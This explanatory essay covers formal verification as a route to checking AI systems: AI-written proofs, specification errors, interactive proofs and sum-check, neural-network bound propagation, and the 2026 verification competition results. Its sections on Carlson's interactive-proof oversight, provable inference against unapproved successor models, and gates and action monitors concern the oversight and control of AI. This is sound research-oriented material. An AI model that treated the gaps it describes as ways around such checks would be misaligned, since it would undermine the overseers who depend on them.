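Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (2026) describes how Claude wrote 13 million lines of Lean in 11 days, about 65 times the length of the seL4 proof. Because this was mathematics, the statement to prove was already precise. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that Claude also proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. These proofs total 180 million lines, according to Smith's *Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (2026).

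The libraries already had fuzz tests, which feed a program large numbers of generated inputs and watch for crashes. Claude turned these tests into specifications and proved that 239 entry points would not crash under stated conditions, according to RBC-Ukraine's Russian-language news report *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*. The proof assistant Rocq (formerly Coq) checked the proofs. The proofs cover single-threaded programs for RISC-V processors in a model of Linux, so they don't apply directly to a program that uses many cores.

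AI can also help when hardware changes. Microsoft's engineers keep adding processor-specific optimisations to SymCrypt, the company's main cryptographic library. A presentation by the developers of Lean (2026) reports that the proofs adapt to these rewrites, and quotes Son Ho of the SymCrypt team: "We are verifying code faster than we can write it."

Checking has kept up so far. Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved the Riemann hypothesis with Claude in November 2026, in about 17 million lines of Lean. The organisation that develops Lean confirmed the proof the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*. Programmers have written versions of Lean's core in several languages. A gate could require all of them to accept a proof, since a bug in one version is unlikely to appear in the others.

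### Mistakes in the specification

As proofs become easier to produce, mistakes in the specification matter more. If the specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof of this would pass any checker. *Verified but Vacuous* (2026) is about failures of this kind in AI-written verified code. The specification for the 123 libraries is also narrow. An image decoder that returned a blank picture for every file could meet it, because it would never crash.

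Ye and colleagues used AI agents to draft specifications and had people review them, but the reviewers missed several errors. To find these errors, Ye and colleagues let agents submit a proof that a reference program fails its specification, that no program can meet a specification, or that several specifications contradict each other. This method can't catch a specification that programs can meet but that describes the wrong behavior, such as the one for sorting.

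AI systems are getting better at writing specifications too. ScienceToStartup, a website that summarises research, reports that Claude Code wrote arguably valid specifications for 98.8% of the problems in CLEVER, a benchmark of small Lean problems. The benchmark's stricter scoring accepted its specifications for 81.3% of the problems that were themselves free of errors. In *Lean Squad*, Syme (2026) reports that agents wrote both the specifications and the proofs for parts of three real programs, with almost no human work. The agents produced more than 1,200 theorems and found bugs in a drone's autopilot.

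An experiment at Anthropic gives some idea of how much depends on knowing the requirement. Researchers gave Claude Mythos 5 old versions of programs containing 21 known bugs and asked it to find the bugs by constructing informal proofs of correctness. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports that it found eight when it had to infer from the code what the program should do, and all 21 when the researchers supplied the rule that each bug broke. Some of the improvement probably came from the rules also showing the model where to look. In ordinary code review without the rules, Mythos 5 found 11 bugs and the newer Mythos 5.2 found 15.

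A correct proof also does not cover the software around the program. A programmer used Claude to test a verified compression program with 105 million runs, and jmason.ie's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) quotes the results. The tests found no memory errors in the program itself, but they found two bugs outside the part the proofs covered.

### How a weak verifier can check a strong prover

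Some proofs may eventually be too long for a checker to read in full. In an interactive proof, the verifier instead asks the prover random questions that only a truthful prover can keep answering correctly.

*Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs* (Carlson, 2021) gives the example of a colour-blind verifier who wants to know whether two wallets differ in colour. She hides them behind her back, swaps them or not at random, and asks the prover which is which. If the wallets look identical, the prover has to guess, and the chance of guessing correctly 20 times in a row is about one in a million. Twenty correct answers therefore convince her that the colours differ, although she can't see the difference herself.

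The sum-check protocol applies this idea to calculations. Suppose a machine has three switches, x, y and z, each either 0 or 1. It overheats if z is on and at least one of the others is on. The polynomial

g(x, y, z) = (x + y − xy)z

equals 1 for every setting that overheats the machine and 0 for every other setting. A prover claims that exactly three of the eight settings overheat it, so that the eight values of g add up to 3. The verifier checks the claim by replacing the switches, one at a time, with random whole numbers from 0 to 100.

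1. The prover adds up g over all settings of y and z, leaves x open, and sends the result, x + 1. The verifier checks that its values at x = 0 and x = 1 add up to 3, which they do: 1 + 2 = 3. It then picks x = 5, so the rest of the sum should be 6.
2. With x = 5, the prover adds up g over z, leaves y open, and sends 5 − 4y. At y = 0 and y = 1 this gives 5 + 1 = 6, as it should. The verifier picks y = 3, so the rest should be −7.
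3. With x = 5 and y = 3, the prover sends −7z. At z = 0 and z = 1 this gives 0 − 7 = −7. The verifier picks z = 10, so g(5, 3, 10) should be −70.
4. The verifier works out g(5, 3, 10) itself. It is (5 + 3 − 15) × 10 = −70, so the verifier accepts the claim.

Suppose the prover falsely claims that the total is 4. It has to begin with a formula whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 4, such as 2x + 1. The true formula is x + 1, and two different straight lines share at most one point. Unless the verifier happens to pick that point, the prover has to defend another false claim in the next round. If the verifier picks x = 5, the prover has to defend 11 when the true value is 6. In the last round, the verifier computes the true value and finds that the prover's claim is false.

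The prover has at most one chance in 101 of escaping in each round, or about 3% over the three rounds. If the verifier picks from 2^61 numbers instead, the chance is below one in 10^17. (Practical versions keep only remainders after division by a large prime, so that the numbers stay short.)

The protocol is more work than adding eight values directly, but with 100 switches it takes only 100 rounds and one evaluation of g, while direct addition would have to cover 2^100 settings. A verifier could use the protocol to confirm that none of those settings is dangerous. If a condition uses the same switch several times, the method still works, but the prover has to send longer polynomials.

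### IP = PSPACE

Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan developed the sum-check protocol, and in 1990 Adi Shamir used their method to prove that IP = PSPACE. Both are classes of yes-or-no problems:

- IP contains the problems for which a prover can convince a fast verifier of every correct "yes", while no prover has more than a small chance of convincing it of a wrong one. "Fast" means that the verifier's time grows at most as a fixed power of the length of the problem.
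- PSPACE contains the problems that a computer can solve with an amount of memory that grows at most as a fixed power of that length, however much time it takes.

Shamir's theorem states that the problems with interactive proofs a verifier can check in polynomial time are exactly those in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. Among the hardest problems in PSPACE is determining whether a given machine with a fixed amount of memory ever reaches a forbidden state.

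The theorem reduces the computation needed to check an answer, but not the computation needed to find it. For a general condition on 100 switches, a prover that added up the 2^100 values at 10^18 per second would need about 40,000 years. The prover can do better only if it finds structure in the problem, as a person does when thinking of an invariant.

### What Carlson's proposal leaves unsolved

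Carlson proposes that people use interactive proofs to check the first generation of general AI, which would then check a more powerful second generation, and so on. This method suits a system that adds hardware because the verifier can have much less computing power than the prover. The chance of error can also be tiny, for example 2^−100 per check.

Carlson lists four prerequisites for using interactive proofs to check an AI system: a property to check, such as alignment with human values; an interactive proof suited to that property; a mathematical representation of the property; and a suitable source of random numbers. The random numbers are easy to supply. Choosing the property and representing it mathematically is the specification problem again, and Carlson concedes that the field has no precise definition of safety. One suggestion is to encode the rules of an AI's control system as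 prime numbers, so that number-theoretic tests could apply to them. These tests could establish facts about the encoded rules, but somebody would still have to show that the rules lead to safe behaviour.

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduces FlashProve, a system that produces a cryptographic proof that a particular model wrote a particular reply. A weak computer can check the proof even when the model is very large. The developers tested it on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters. Checking the proof for a request of 1,024 tokens took about 21 seconds on a single processor thread, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026). Each graphics processor did about 72 times less work than it does with ordinary software.

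An operator could use such a proof to confirm that a reply came from an approved model and not from an unapproved successor. The proof doesn't show that the reply is safe, or that the operator was right to approve the model.

### The behaviour is in the weights

Even reading a neural network's code shows little about what the network does. The architecture sets the number of layers and how they connect, but the answers depend on the weights, which are numbers set by training. For example, a single artificial neuron might compute ReLU(wx), where w is the weight, x is the input, and ReLU replaces any negative number with zero. For positive x, the output rises with x if w is 1 but is always zero if w is −1.

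A neural network with a fixed architecture can still behave in an enormous range of ways, depending on its weights. A proof about the architecture alone can establish that the network halts and how much memory it needs, but it can't establish much about the network's answers. A self-improving system could retrain itself every night without changing a line of code, and each new set of weights would need a new proof.

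### Carrying bounds through a network

To prove something about a particular set of weights, a verifier can start with a range of possible inputs and work out what range each layer can produce. Take a small network with inputs x and y, each between 0 and 1. It has two neurons and adds their values:

a = ReLU(x − y)
b = ReLU(y − x)
output = a + b

The requirement is that the output never exceeds 1.5.

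1. x − y lies between −1 and 1, and so does y − x.
2. ReLU replaces negative values with zero, so a and b each lie between 0 and 1.
3. The output therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This is correct but too loose to prove the requirement. The neurons a and b are never both positive, so the output can't reach 2, but the ranges don't include how the two neurons depend on each other.

Better methods keep track of this by bounding each ReLU with a straight line. Write d for x − y. When d is between −1 and 1, a = ReLU(d) is at most (1 + d)/2. Similarly, b is at most (1 − d)/2. When the verifier adds the two bounds, d cancels out, and the output is at most 1. This proves the requirement for all of the infinitely many inputs.

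In larger networks, even straight-line bounds are usually somewhat loose. The verifier then picks a neuron and considers two cases. If d is zero or more, ReLU(d) is exactly d, and if d is negative, it is exactly 0. The verifier calculates new bounds for each case and keeps splitting until it has proved the requirement or found an input that violates it. With 300 neurons there could be 2^300 cases, or about 2 × 10^90, though good bounds usually let the verifier skip most of them.

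### Why exact verification is NP-complete

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that deciding whether a ReLU network has an input that violates a requirement is NP-complete. A violation is quick to confirm once found, but a fast method for always deciding whether one exists would also solve thousands of other problems for which nobody knows a fast method.

One of these problems is 3-SAT. It asks whether some choice of 0 or 1 for each variable can meet a whole list of conditions such as "x is 1, or y is 1, or z is 0". A ReLU network can represent such a list:

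- For this condition, add the neuron ReLU(z − x − y). It gives 1 if the condition fails (x = 0, y = 0, z = 1) and 0 for every other choice. Other conditions have similar neurons, and the first output adds them all up.
- The inputs can be fractions, so the network also computes x − ReLU(2x − 1) for each variable. Between 0 and 1, this is zero only at the two ends. The second output adds up these values.

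Some input makes both of the network's outputs zero exactly when some assignment of true and false values satisfies every condition in the 3-SAT problem. A method that could quickly verify every ReLU network could therefore also quickly solve 3-SAT.

Like the undecidability theorems, this result is about the worst case. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that four of the 13 tools solved all 100 networks built from 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables.

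### The largest networks verified in 2026

The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, carries linear bounds through the network and splits neurons as described above. These are some of its results:

| Networks | Parameters | Question | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | Does every state marked safe meet the constraints and lead only to other such states? | 6 | 6 | 0 |
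| ACAS Xu, which advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | Does the advice meet ten requirements over ranges of flight conditions? | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | Does the label stay the same if each colour value changes by at most 1/255? | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | Does the label stay the same after small changes to the image? | 139 | 38 | 23 |
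| VGGNet16, an image classifier | 138 million | Does the label stay the same after changes to one or more pixels? | 18 | 0 | 0 |

Verification tools have improved. The first attempts to verify ACAS Xu took from seconds to days per question, and some never finished. In the competition, three tools answered all 186 questions, with less than two minutes allowed for each question.

Size is only part of the difficulty. α,β-CROWN answered every question about VGGNet16, which has almost 2,000 times as many parameters as the vision transformers. Transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, contain operations that are harder to bound than ReLU. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 transformer questions, but the benchmark is a poor test of whether those proofs are correct because its designers had removed the cases in which they could find a violation. ACT gave ten wrong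 answers elsewhere in the competition.

Even the largest of these networks is small by current standards. Llama 4 Maverick has about 2,900 times as many parameters as VGGNet16 and more than five million times as many as the vision transformers. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) checks whether the next token from GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters, stays the same after tiny changes to the input's numerical representation. Its method multiplies an estimated error by a safety factor of 2. This factor led to no wrong verdicts in 150 tests on GPT-2, but the tests don't prove that it is always large enough.

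The questions about the image networks are also far from testing general safety, because a classifier that labels every picture "cat" would pass them all. The questions about aircraft and controllers are closer to what designers want to know, because they cover whole ranges of situations, but those networks have only two to six inputs. Nobody has a precise requirement for a language model that could be added to the table.

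Most of these tools would also need changes before they could be part of a gate. They don't have to supply a proof that a small checker could confirm, though Ladner and colleagues want future competitions to require one. Six of the other tools gave at least two wrong or unsupported answers. Many of the tools also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, so a result close to the limit might not hold on a chip that rounds differently.

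### What designers can prove today

The present boundary between proof and testing runs through the middle of a modern AI system:

| Part of the system | What designers can prove | What they still have to test or judge |
|---|---|---|
| Proof checker, action monitor, budget meter | It follows its written rules in every case | Whether the rules prevent harm |
| Kernel, compiler, ordinary libraries | The code meets its specification on the modelled hardware | Whether the specification and the hardware model are right |
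| Small network with a few inputs | Its outputs stay within limits over a whole range of inputs | Whether real inputs stay in that range |
| Image network with millions of parameters | Its label survives small changes to particular images | Whether it labels new images correctly |
| Large language model | It stops at a token limit, and a given reply came from a given set of weights | Whether its answers and plans are safe |

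Statistical gates can make tests of a language model more reliable, but they limit only the chance or frequency of bad changes and can miss rare disasters.

An action monitor needs no new proof when the model it monitors becomes a thousand times larger. But if operators use new hardware mainly to train and run larger models, most of the growth will be in the models, the part of the system designers can prove the least about.
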